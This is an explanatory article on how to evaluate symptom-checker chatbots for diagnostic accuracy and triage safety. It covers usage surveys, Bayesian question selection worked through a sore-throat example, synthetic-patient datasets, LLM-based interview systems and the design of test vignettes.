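# Evaluating symptom-checker chatbots for accuracy and safety

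## What symptom checkers do and what an evaluation must show

A symptom checker is software that takes a layperson's symptoms and returns possible diseases, advice on how urgently to seek care, or both. Some are questionnaires on a website or in an app. Others are chatbots that run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and composes its own answers. People often consult symptom checkers before speaking to a clinician, and sometimes to decide whether to speak to one. A wrong answer can lead a seriously ill person to stay home or a healthy one to go to a crowded emergency department.

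Systematic testing began in 2015 with an audit of 23 symptom checkers, and researchers have argued about the method ever since. In *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) trace the procedure of most later studies to that audit and collect the complaints against it. Critics object that the test cases come from textbooks and don't resemble the problems users bring, that one person usually enters all the cases, and that studies determine the correct answers in different ways and report scores that can't be compared.

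### One session, from complaint to advice

Suppose a 24-year-old woman has had a sore throat for three days. At 10 p.m. she opens a symptom checker on her phone and types, in her own words, that her throat is very sore and it hurts to swallow.

Follow-up questions come next. Does she have a fever, a cough, or a runny nose? Is the pain worse on one side? Can she open her mouth fully and swallow her saliva? The answers help distinguish diseases that begin with similar symptoms. A cough and a runny nose point to a virus. Fever without a cough makes strep throat, a bacterial infection, more likely. Severe pain on one side and trouble opening the mouth suggest a peritonsillar abscess, a pocket of pus beside the tonsil that needs hospital treatment the same day.

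Suppose the patient reports a mild fever, a cough and no trouble opening her mouth. The system lists viral sore throat first, then strep throat, then glandular fever. Doctors call this a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. Some systems also give each disease a probability, as a percentage or in a word such as "likely".

Triage follows the list, and means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. The chatbot tells her that she can stay at home, but should see a doctor if her throat is no better in a week and go to an emergency department if she struggles to breathe or to swallow saliva. It ends the session by advising her to drink plenty of fluids, take paracetamol within the dose on the packet, and not take the old antibiotics she has at home.

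In practice, chatbots often give advice before asking about the user's symptoms. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives the example of a user who felt dizzy and asked ChatGPT-5.5 with Extended Thinking what to do on May 20, 2026. The reply began with self-care (sit down, sip water, eat something light), followed by a long list of warning signs that call for an ambulance and then common causes. Only at the end did it ask the questions that would have shown which of this applied. Hua and colleagues say the right next step was to ask, with a brief safety precaution. They tested 11 models on patient messages that disclose a case in stages. Even when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the models stuck to asking in only 33.5% of the responses where asking was correct. GPT-5.5 sorted the responses into categories, so this figure depends partly on its classifications.

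### Three kinds of system

Questionnaire checkers, the oldest kind, ask the user prepared questions and choose their output from a prepared set. Examples are Ada, an app from a Berlin company; the checker from the Polish company Infermedica, which insurers and clinics build into their own websites; and NHS 111 online, the web version of England's telephone line for urgent care. NHS 111 online directs people to a service without listing possible diseases, so a tester can score its triage but not its diagnostic accuracy.

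General chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini accept any question in any wording, and by default they let the user lead the conversation. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots. One was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since superseded, instructed only to keep to health topics. The other four were instructed to draw out more information before settling on a list of diseases. Measured against the diagnoses that some participants reported from their own clinicians, these four were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one. An evaluation of an LLM therefore always tests the model and its instructions together.

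Since January 2026, companies have also offered health products built on general chatbots. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space inside ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and wellness apps, available at first to a small group. In July, OpenAI opened it to adult users across the United States. By then, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, the company had renamed it "Health in ChatGPT" and moved it into the main chat. Microsoft introduced Copilot Health in March. Other entrants include Anthropic, Amazon's One Medical and the records company Epic, which has a companion named Emmie (MedCity News, 2026).

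These products change quickly enough to make a comparison unreliable. OpenAI reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when a person may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. A result for "ChatGPT Health" from that spring therefore describes a product with a different name and place in the interface, and quite possibly a different model. A tester with an empty account may also see different advice from a user whose connected records include a medication list.

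### How many people use them, and for what

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. In the past year, 32% had used an AI chatbot for health information or advice. 27% had used one to look up symptoms or general information about a condition, and 16% had used one for help deciding whether to seek care. In a second KFF (2026) poll, from May, 29% used chatbots for health information or advice at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024.

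The Pew Research Center ran a more recent survey of 3,488 US adults in late June. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, 25% to figure out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The difference between KFF's 27% and Pew's 25% does not show that use declined, because KFF's question included general reading about a condition and covered one year, whereas Pew asked about finding the cause of symptoms, with no time limit.

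The companies' own counts are much larger because they are global. OpenAI reported that 230 million people a week asked health questions in January, and more than 300 million by July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Microsoft counts over 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products.

Most health conversations on Copilot are not symptom checking. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026. Nearly one in five concerned a particular person's symptoms or conditions. EMARKETER's *Microsoft launches AI-powered Copilot Health for patient data and insights* splits that share into 11% on symptoms and 8% on conditions. The 11% also includes questions about lab results and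 drug side effects, and only a little under half of it concerns new or recurring symptoms. So roughly 5% of health conversations on Copilot involve a person describing what they feel, which is the situation most evaluations imitate. The true share is probably higher, because some people phrase a private worry as a general question.

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the full chat histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 health conversations. Symptom questions made up 15% to 18% of these, depending on the country.

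Two patterns in the Copilot data matter for test design. One in seven conversations about symptoms and conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child or an ageing parent, and a parent cannot report how a toddler's throat feels. Symptom questions also became more common in the evening and at night, when advice to see a family doctor the same day is of little use.

There is less data on what people do afterwards. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had used AI for a physical health question later saw a clinician. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of the AI's answers, which it estimates is equivalent to 14 million US adults. Some of the skipped visits were surely unnecessary, since a doctor can do little for most viral sore throats, but the surveys cannot distinguish these from the visits that were needed.

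An evaluator has to test a system for the ways people use it, regardless of its stated purpose. OpenAI said at the launch of ChatGPT Health that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but a quarter of US adults use chatbots to find the cause of their symptoms.

### Four questions an evaluation can answer

Most tests use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients that give age, sex, complaint, and a few findings. Each vignette has a reference answer, the diagnosis or urgency level that the study treats as correct. Many papers call this answer the "gold standard", though it is often the agreed opinion of two or three physicians.

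A tester can use such vignettes to check whether the disease list and stated probabilities are right and whether the advice is safe. Finding out whether people decide better with the system than without it requires human participants.

The most familiar test of a symptom checker counts how often the correct disease appears among the first one, three or five entries in its disease list. Breda and colleagues reported a top-five accuracy of 77.7% in their Fitbit study and 72.6% in a second sample from the general US population. They acknowledge as a limitation that participants reported the reference diagnoses themselves.

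A symptom checker can rank the possible causes correctly and still give misleading probabilities. Suppose a chatbot tells each of 100 people with sore throats that there is a 95% chance a virus is the cause. If the chatbot is well calibrated, about 95 of them have a virus. If only 70 do, a virus was still the best cause to list first, so a score based on the ranking would miss the error. But the other 30 had reason to get a strep test, and the chatbot in effect told them they hardly needed one.

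Safety concerns what the chatbot tells the person to do. Testers call advice under-triage if it is less urgent than the reference answer, which risks delayed care, and over-triage if it is more urgent, which risks needless visits and worry. Hua and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged about half of the clear emergencies and over-triaged nearly two thirds of the cases fit for home care. A wrong diagnosis can still lead to safe advice, as when a chatbot confuses two harmless viruses that both call for rest and fluids. A correct diagnosis can also come with dangerous advice, such as an appointment next week for an abscess. Kopka and Feufel make triage the main outcome of their framework because they consider it the most useful information for a layperson.

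Evaluations of safety should also cover self-care advice, which can be safe for one user and risky for another. Fasting, for example, is harmless for most healthy adults but risky for someone with an ulcer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to rate the ChatGPT responses in their collection, which came from models between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2. Gemini rated about one in five health conversations high-risk, and the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when it was also given what the user had disclosed in earlier conversations. Because the ratings came from a model and not a clinician, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat them as a measure of risk, not of harm done.

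Broad quality scores can miss badly timed advice. OpenAI evaluates the model behind ChatGPT Health with HealthBench, a benchmark that scores responses against physician-written criteria, including safety and appropriate escalation. Hua and colleagues argue that a model can do well on such benchmarks and still reassure, refer or escalate at the wrong moment in a conversation.

A chatbot can also pass a test of its disease list and still leave a user worse off. Suppose the woman with the sore throat has an abscess this time. A tester enters the full vignette: four days of pain, worse on the right, high fever, muffled voice, and a mouth that opens only a little. The chatbot lists peritonsillar abscess first, and the case counts as correct. At home, the woman types only that she has a bad sore throat and asks what she can take for it. She leaves out her stiff jaw, which she blames on sleeping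 badly. The chatbot says she may have a virus and suggests fluids and painkillers, so she goes to bed. Without the chatbot, she would have phoned a doctor, because no sore throat had ever hurt this much.

Bean and colleagues (2025), cited by Breda and colleagues, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ and found that accuracy fell from about 95% when the models received written cases directly to about 35% when laypeople relayed them. Kopka and Feufel call performance on vignettes "technical accuracy" and regard it as a filter. In their view, a tool that does well should next be tested in a study in which laypeople use it to make decisions, and then in a clinical trial with patients.

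Such a study needs a comparison group, and the choice of group can determine the result. When YouGov asked Americans where they turn first for health information, 24% named a search engine, 22% a health professional and 8% an AI tool. Volunteers who are not allowed to consult anything therefore poorly represent what people do without a chatbot, and a chatbot that outperforms them may still do no better than an ordinary web search.

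## How a system chooses its questions and ranks diseases

A symptom checker can't examine a patient or run tests, so its list of diseases can only be as good as the history it collects. In *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, Fukuzawa, Yanagita and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, 30 of the vignettes from the 2015 audit, once with the history alone and once with examination findings and test results added. ChatGPT named the correct disease in 23 cases from the history alone and in 28 with the added information. With only the history, it mistook a case of appendicitis for gastroenteritis. The vignette did not record whether the pain had moved, as appendicitis pain typically does. GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer models also can't use information that nobody asked for.

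Ada and similar questionnaires use stored probabilities to calculate which question to ask next. A chatbot generates its questions the same way it generates the rest of its text. Several research systems from 2026 use both methods.

### Bayes' rule applied to a sore throat

In its simplest form, a checker that calculates its questions needs a table with a row for each disease and a column for each symptom. Each cell holds the probability that a person with the disease has the symptom. The checker also needs a prior for each disease, its probability before the first question. *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?* reports that doctors entered the diseases and symptoms in Ada DX, a diagnostic support system, from the medical literature, and that the priors came from epidemiological data.

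Suppose a patient has a sore throat and the table holds only three diseases. (All numbers in this example are invented.) A viral infection has a prior of 0.80, strep throat 0.15 and glandular fever 0.05. The checker asks whether she has a cough. People with the viral infection answer yes with probability 0.6, people with strep with 0.2, and people with glandular fever with 0.4. She answers no. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each disease:

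P(disease | answer) = P(disease) × P(answer | disease) ÷ P(answer)

In practice the checker multiplies each prior by the probability of the answer and divides by the sum of the products, here 0.47.

| Disease | Before the question | Probability of "no cough" | Product | After "no cough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral infection | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Strep throat | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
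| Glandular fever | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

"No cough" is twice as likely with strep as with a virus, but the virus still ranks first because it was much more probable before the patient answered. At a university clinic where glandular fever is common, the same answer should produce a different list.

Real users rarely answer so clearly. *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which a language model reads the patient's replies and words the questions, while a separate program calculates the probabilities. The system gives each reply a weight c, which is 1 for a plain "no" and 0.5 for something like "I don't think so". It then replaces P(answer | disease) with c × P(answer | disease) + (1 − c), so that a vague reply changes the disease probabilities less. If the patient had said "I don't think so" when asked about a cough, the probability of strep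 would have risen to 0.18 instead of 0.26.

### Picking the question with the most to gain

To choose a question, the checker first measures how uncertain the list is, usually by its entropy. This is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. Entropy is zero bits when one disease is certain and about 1.58 bits when three are equally likely. The sore-throat list starts at 0.88 bits. A question's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

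The answer to the cough question has a 0.53 probability of being "yes", which would leave 0.54 bits of uncertainty. A "no", with a probability of 0.47, would leave 1.13 bits, more than at the start, because it makes the leading disease less likely. The weighted average is 0.82 bits, so the expected gain from asking is about 0.06 bits.

A second question is whether the patient has been exhausted for over a week. The probability of a "yes" is 0.05 for people with a viral infection or strep and 0.8 for people with glandular fever. A "yes" would put the virus and glandular fever at 46% each and leave 1.34 bits of uncertainty, but it comes up less than one time in ten. A "no" cuts glandular fever to about 1% and leaves 0.71 bits. On average 0.76 bits remain, a gain of about 0.12. The checker should therefore ask about exhaustion first, because long exhaustion is sixteen times as likely in glandular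 fever as in the other two diseases, whereas coughs are fairly common in all three. If a patient has no cough and has been exhausted for over a week, glandular fever ranks first, at 52%.

Ada's app works on this principle, according to *Patients’ Utilization and Perception of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Symptom Assessment*. It uses a Bayesian network, which is similar to the table but more flexible. It chooses questions by information-theoretic methods and tries not to ask too many.

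This method chooses each question without planning the ones after it, and it tries to distinguish between all the diseases in the table. Kesmen and colleagues tried giving extra weight to questions that separate the three leading diseases. In a test on 50 synthetic patients, the first disease on the list was correct 76% of the time without the extra weight and 72% to 88% of the time with it, depending on how large the weight was and when it was introduced. The best figure is probably too high, because there were so few patients and the settings were compared on those same patients.

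### Safety questions with almost no information gain

We can add a fourth disease to the table, a peritonsillar abscess with a prior of 0.001, and assume that 80% of people with an abscess have trouble swallowing their saliva, against 1% of people with any of the other three diseases. Asking about this symptom gains about 0.005 bits, a fourteenth of what the cough question gains, because the answer will almost certainly be no. A checker that always picks the most informative question could therefore finish the interview without asking about it. Yet a "yes" would raise the probability of an abscess from 0.1% to about 7%, and anyone with a 7% chance of an abscess beside the airway should get medical care without delay.

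Entropy treats every confusion between two diseases as equally bad. Accounting for harm changes the order of the questions. Suppose a missed abscess counts as 1,000 units of harm and an urgent examination as 10. Without the saliva question, the checker leaves the patient at home, with an expected harm of 1. If it asks the question and sends her in only after a "yes", the expected harm falls to about 0.3. The exhaustion question provides 0.12 bits of information but barely reduces expected harm, because a virus and glandular fever both call for rest at home that night.

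Developers can handle this by requiring every patient with a given complaint to answer a fixed set of warning-sign questions, or by factoring urgency into the choice of questions. *Improving Emergency Department Patient-Physician Conversation Through an Artificial Intelligence Symptom-Taking Tool* describes an Ada prototype that used the second approach, selecting questions by both the probability and the urgency of the possible conditions.

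### When to stop asking

The simplest stopping rule ends the interview once the leading disease reaches a threshold probability, such as 80%. In the sore-throat example, that rule would end the interview before the first question, since the virus starts at 80%. Kesmen and colleagues therefore require at least 12 questions. After that, their system stops as soon as the leading disease reaches the threshold. If it runs out of questions first, it gives no diagnosis.

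Raising the threshold makes the system's diagnoses more accurate but leaves more patients without one. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reading the replies of 50 synthetic patients, a threshold of 0.2 produced a diagnosis for 96% of them, and 77% of those diagnoses were correct. At 0.95, the system diagnosed only 58% of the patients, and about 97% of those diagnoses were correct. That accuracy figure is a poor measure of a symptom checker's safety because it leaves out the other 42%, and someone with chest pain and no diagnosis still needs to know whether to call an ambulance.

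A threshold also ignores the drawbacks of asking another question. *The Curious Language Model* (2025) treats stopping as a decision, made at every step, between answering now and spending time or money to gather more information. A similar trade-off applies to symptom checkers, because users abandon long questionnaires.

### Symptoms that come together

Updating on one answer after another, as above, is valid only if the answers are independent among people with the same disease, but real symptoms come in groups. Suppose the checker asks whether it hurts to swallow and later whether it hurts to eat, and each "yes" is twice as likely with strep as with a virus. After "no cough", the odds of strep against a virus are 3 to 8. The first "yes" correctly raises them to 3 to 4. The second raises them to 3 to 2 and wrongly puts strep first, because the checker has counted the same pain twice.

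This kind of table also assumes that each patient has exactly one disease. Many medical networks relax that assumption with a "noisy-OR" rule, under which each disease present has its own chance of causing a symptom, and the symptom appears if at least one of them causes it. In *ProbMedTOD*, Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) build a noisy-OR network but still calculate as if only one disease were present, because that is fast enough for a live conversation.

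A disease missing from the table has a probability of zero, whatever the patient says. In the three-disease version of the example, the checker would diagnose a patient with an abscess as having strep or glandular fever, possibly with high confidence. A tester should therefore get the list of diseases the checker can name and include some cases from outside it. The tester can also enter one symptom in two wordings to see whether the second changes the probabilities again, and answer "not sure" to every question to see whether the checker still settles on a diagnosis.

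Evaluators need to read the transcript as well as check the result. Kesmen and colleagues print an interview with a simulated patient who has chest pain from a collapsed lung. The system asked what colour the patient's rash was, though nobody had mentioned a rash. Four questions after being told that the patient smokes, it asked whether the patient was a former smoker. None of its 15 questions was about breathlessness. It still finished with the correct diagnosis at 99.9%, so these faults would not lower its score on a test that checked only the disease list.

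### Ranking diseases by what they explain

In 2020 Richens, Lee and Johri, researchers at Babylon Health, a London company with a symptom checker, argued that ranking diseases by probability can put them in the wrong order even when the probabilities are correct. Their paper, *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, gives the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among elderly smokers, so it gets a high probability, but it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms, and a good doctor would suggest angina instead.

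To fix this, they rank diseases by a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened if something had been different. One measure, expected disablement, is the number of the patient's symptoms expected to disappear if the disease were cured. The other, expected sufficiency, is the number expected to remain if every other cause were switched off.

An invented case shows how the ranking can reverse. In a group of heavy smokers, 60% have emphysema, which causes chest pain in 2% of those who have it. Angina affects 10% and causes chest pain in 70% of those who have it. All other causes together produce chest pain in 5% of people. For a patient with chest pain, a noisy-OR network gives a 63% probability of emphysema and a 57% probability of angina (a patient can have both). The expected sufficiency is 0.09 for emphysema and 0.55 for angina, so ranking by expected sufficiency puts angina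 first.

Richens and colleagues tested the idea on 1,671 vignettes, using a network built by doctors and epidemiologists. Each of 44 doctors also diagnosed a share of the cases, and the algorithms could list as many diseases per case as the doctor had. The correct disease was on the list in 72.52% of cases when the diseases were ranked by probability and in 77.26% when they were ranked by expected sufficiency. The doctors averaged 71.40%. Both rankings used the same network, so the improvement came from the change in ranking. The gain was 2.5 percentage points for first place and larger further down the list. A panel of doctors wrote the cases to show typical presentations, so these figures don't transfer to what users type at home.

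An evaluator is most likely to be misled by how such a system displays its results. Expected sufficiency counts symptoms and is not a probability, so a checker that sorts by it but prints probabilities beside the names would list angina at 57% above emphysema at 63%. The ranking can also push down a disease that makes the patient's other illnesses more dangerous. Emphysema, for example, may not explain the chest pain, but it matters a good deal if the patient also has pneumonia.

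### Question policies learned from synthetic patients

A developer can skip the calculation and train a program to choose questions by trial and error or from examples. This takes far more recorded interviews than are publicly available, so researchers generate synthetic patients. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022), the best-known collection, supplied the patients for the MoBayes experiments above. It contains about 1.3 million patients, each with one of 49 diseases that involve cough, sore throat or breathing problems. For each patient, a program drew an age, a sex and a region, then a disease, and then the symptoms and medical history that go with it.

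These simulated patients have simpler patterns of symptoms than real ones. Once the program had fixed a patient's disease, age and sex, it drew most symptoms independently of each other, so the independence assumption, which fails in real patients, largely holds here. Fansi Tchango and colleagues also raised the rates of very rare diseases to 10% and cut those of very common ones to 100%, since otherwise three diseases would have accounted for more than half the patients. Finally, they ran every patient through a commercial rule-based diagnostic system and discarded those whose disease it failed to list, which probably removed many of the atypical patients on whom a checker most needs testing.

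Two programs trained on this collection almost always ranked the correct disease first. One, which learned by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards), did so for 99.2% of test patients, asking 6.7 questions on average. The other, which learned from examples, did so for 97.2%, asking about 18 questions. The chatbots in the Fitbit study, which questioned real people, did much worse. The gap is mostly because the two programs could learn the regularities of the generator that made their patients.

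The quicker program also collected only a third of the symptoms and history items that the patients had. It had learned to reach the label in few questions, which leaves a doctor with little information. When Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained it to reproduce a full differential diagnosis instead, it asked more questions and collected 55%. A doctor who reviewed the case of a 79-year-old woman with chest pain on exertion and a collapsed lung said that at her age the history has to cover the heart thoroughly, even though the answers will be "no" and the correct label is not a heart condition. Both programs treated all diseases as equally important, although the collection gives each one a severity level.

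The flattened disease rates in DDXPlus can mislead anyone who uses it to study priors. Kesmen and colleagues compared a prior based on DDXPlus frequencies with one that treats all 49 diseases as equally likely, and accuracy was 70% with each. They attribute this to the 12-question minimum, which provides enough evidence to outweigh the prior. But the DDXPlus frequencies lack most of the natural variation in disease rates. Among real users, who have colds far more often than collapsed lungs, a flat prior should reduce accuracy more.

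Evaluators should test a learned policy on patients who come from a different source than its training data and whose symptoms occur together as they do in real life. It also helps to count how often the policy asks about warning signs, since its training may not have rewarded those questions.

### Chatbots that interview without a table

A general chatbot needs only an instruction to interview the user and then list the likely diseases. It generates each question as a continuation of the conversation. It may write that a virus is "80% likely", but it produces that figure the same way as the words around it, and a tester has no table of probabilities to inspect. Its advantage is that it isn't limited to 49 diseases and can use whatever the user volunteers.

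How well a chatbot interviews a patient depends heavily on its instructions, as the Fitbit study found. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) shows how an unguided interview can go wrong. Llama 3.3-70B, an open model from Meta that newer ones have since overtaken, questioned a simulated 50-year-old man who had had severe lower chest pain for an hour. It asked ten questions, nearly all about the heart, lungs and chest wall, and concluded that he had acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, when he actually had acute pancreatitis. A guided version of the same model asked whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had vomited or been drinking alcohol, and diagnosed him correctly.

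Acute coronary syndrome was the wrong diagnosis, but it was safer than a diagnosis that kept the man at home, because it would have sent him to hospital, where he needed to be. However, both versions asked him ten questions when they should have told him to call an ambulance after the first or second. Testers should record whether urgent advice appears and at which turn.

Chatbots can also behave differently from one run to the next, so a tester should repeat each case and compare the questions as well as the diagnoses. A test that uses only cooperative simulated patients would miss problems that appear with less cooperative ones. When patients in the MoBayes tests were distrustful and gave short answers, a chatbot from the GPT-5.4 family working alone offered a diagnosis in only 36% of cases, compared with 96% for the system with the table.

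### AMIE's running notes

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) gives the chatbot a structure to work in but no probability table. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that 100 patients at a Boston clinic used before an appointment. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no additional medical training, and Google has since replaced that model. Throughout the conversation, AMIE keeps notes that the patient doesn't see: a summary of the patient, a working differential diagnosis, a list of the information still missing and a draft plan for next steps.

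The interview has five phases, each with its own instructions. During intake, AMIE collects basic details and the main complaint. It then takes the history, drawing its questions from the working differential and the list of gaps. In the third phase, diagnostic validation, it asks questions to separate the remaining candidates, revises the differential if necessary, and reads its summary back to the patient for correction. It waits until the fourth phase to present possible diagnoses and next steps, which it words as things to discuss with a doctor. The last phase is for the patient's questions, and AMIE can still change its assessment if something new comes up.

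The notes give the interview a purpose that a chatbot without them may lose after a dozen turns. Developers can also log the notes, so testers can see whether a missed diagnosis was never on the working list or was dropped too early. But the notes can also preserve a mistake. If AMIE wrongly records in the second phase that the patient has no fever, every later question builds on that error, and the patient has to notice it in the summary. Testers can plant a contradiction early in the conversation and check whether it remains after the system reads the summary back.

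The system doesn't give advice until the fourth phase. That order is reasonable for patients whom clinic staff have already judged not to need emergency care, as in Boston, but nobody screens people who open a symptom checker at home. A test for home use should put a warning sign in the patient's first message and check whether the system skips ahead to advice.

### Language models joined to explicit probabilities

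The systems that combine the two approaches differ in how much they leave to the language model. MoBayes uses it only to read replies and word questions. In *BALAR* (2026), the model also fills in the table with words such as "likely", "neutral" and "unlikely", which the program converts into numbers before picking the question expected to provide the most information. MedClarify has the model propose the diseases, attach a confidence to each and write the candidate questions. The program then calculates which question would reduce uncertainty most, treating closely related diseases as nearly the same so that it doesn't use a question to distinguish two kinds of pneumonia. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) skips this calculation and bases its follow-up questions on points where the candidate diagnoses differ and on deliberate challenges to the leading one.

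Wong and colleagues report an improvement of about 27 percentage points over a model that had to diagnose an incomplete case without asking any questions. The gain was only 5.7 points when the same model asked its own questions, as an ordinary chatbot can.

Kesmen and colleagues found a larger difference. On 50 DDXPlus patients, MoBayes with the small GPT-5.4-nano put the correct disease first in 78% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone managed 60% each. But the table MoBayes used came from a million other DDXPlus patients, so it already reflected how the test patients were generated. In a control test where language models supplied both the table and the patients, MoBayes scored 70% against 72% for GPT-5.4 alone, and 64% against 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. It was much cheaper to run but no more accurate. Kesmen and colleagues attribute MoBayes's advantage to the separation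 of language from reasoning, but the control test suggests that much of it came from the table.

The most recent results are similar. In November 2026, Saley and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash build a network from patient notes and medical websites, then gave the network's probabilities to several models during interviews with 882 DDXPlus patients. With the probabilities, the small Qwen3 4B ranked the correct disease first in 47% of cases, up from 37%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70% to 67%. On 197 lung cases from real hospital records, Gemini's top-one accuracy rose from 63% to 64%, but its top-five accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. Saley and colleagues think large models already do most of this reasoning implicitly. The network's probabilities were overconfident until the researchers rescaled them.

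For a strong current model, the main reasons to use an explicit table are cost and being able to see which answers moved each disease up or down the ranking. Accuracy is a much weaker reason. Seeing the effect of each answer helps an evaluator only if the table suits the patients. When Kesmen and colleagues gave each system patients generated by the other company's model, accuracy fell from 70% to 52% with the GPT table and from 64% to 42% with the Gemini table. The two tables shared only 45 symptoms and other features, out of 160 in one and 89 in the other.

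The connection between the language model and the table program also needs to be tested separately. Across six language models, MoBayes made 83 wrong diagnoses on the DDXPlus patients. In 41 of them, the table program had received several reports of symptoms the patient did not have, because the simulated patient had made them up or the language model had misread the reply. To find the source of such errors, a tester can rerun each failed case and feed the correct findings straight into the program. If the diagnosis is still wrong, the error is in the table; otherwise it arose in the conversation, through the questions asked, the patient's answers or the model's reading of them.

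## Choosing test cases and fixing the correct answers

In *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, a 2015 *BMJ* audit that later studies copied, Semigran, Linder and colleagues tested 23 free checkers on 45 vignettes. Fifteen vignettes described emergencies, such as a blood clot in the lung; fifteen described conditions that called for a doctor's appointment, such as a middle-ear infection; and fifteen described problems that people can treat at home, such as a cold. Two physicians separately judged the urgency of each case, then discussed their disagreements. A single researcher entered the cases into the checkers.

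| Result | Share of evaluations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease listed first | 34% | 31–37% |
| Correct disease among the first 20 | 58% | 55–62% |
| Appropriate triage, all cases | 57% | 52–61% |
| Appropriate triage, emergencies | 80% | 75–86% |
| Appropriate triage, non-emergencies | 55% | 47–63% |
| Appropriate triage, self-care cases | 33% | 26–40% |

Semigran and colleagues concluded that the checkers were generally risk averse, since they sent many people who could have stayed at home to a doctor. The averages hide large differences between checkers. The best checker gave appropriate triage advice in 78% of its cases and the worst in 33%. The share of cases in which a checker listed the correct disease first ranged from 5% to 50%, according to Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*. *Digital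 and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* reports that when Semigran and colleagues later compared the checkers with physicians on 43 vignettes, the physicians listed the correct disease first in 72.1% of cases and among their first three in 84.3%, against 34% and 51.2% for the checkers.

Comstock (2015) reported for the news site MobiHealthNews that eleven checkers gave both diagnoses and triage advice, eight gave only diagnoses and four gave only triage advice. The 15 checkers that gave triage advice could have produced 675 triage results from 45 cases each, but the triage percentages are based on 532, so about a fifth of the possible results are missing.

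In early 2020, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues ran the same 45 cases through 22 checkers (*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, 2022). The median triage accuracy was 55.8%, close to the 59.1% of 2015, but the newer checkers missed more than 40% of the emergencies. A table in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* lists several other studies, including tests of LLMs, that took both their cases and their reference answers from the audit.

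*Online Symptom Checkers* (Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2022) proposed 15 requirements for a better procedure. Kopka and Feufel have since combined the available research into the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF), which lists the evaluator's choices in order. To test the disease list, evaluators also need a rule for when a listed disease counts as a match, which SCARF does not supply.

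### The intended use and the people

An evaluator first writes down which decision the system is supposed to help with, and for whom. "Adults deciding at home whether a new symptom needs care" and "patients with joint pain deciding whether to see a rheumatologist" are both specific enough to work with, but they need completely different sets of cases.

Without this step, a score has no clear meaning. Wallace and colleagues compared eight studies of the WebMD symptom checker. The checker put the correct disease first in 3% of cases in a study that used emergency department records of patients with hepatitis C, and in 53% in a study that used vignettes of conditions relevant to Australia. WebMD may have changed between the studies, but the cases differed far more.

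The mix of urgency levels also affects the score. Semigran and colleagues divided their cases equally among three levels, a mix unlikely to match any real group of users. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of a checker's users have an emergency, 45% need an appointment and 50% can look after themselves. With the audit's accuracy at each level, the overall figure would be 0.05 × 80% + 0.45 × 55% + 0.50 × 33%, or about 45% instead of 57%. Reporting accuracy for each level lets readers recalculate the overall figure for their own users.

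Some textbook cases also describe problems that hardly anyone would take to a symptom checker. Kopka and Feufel give the example of recurrent mouth ulcers, which may be puzzling the first time but are easy to recognise after that.

### Complaints from real users

Clinicians write most vignettes already knowing the diagnosis. One of the audit's cases describes a man with a painful eye who has tenderness and redness "on the midline of the lower eyelid near the lid margin". A doctor reading that thinks of a stye at once, but the man would probably have typed that his eye was swollen and sore.

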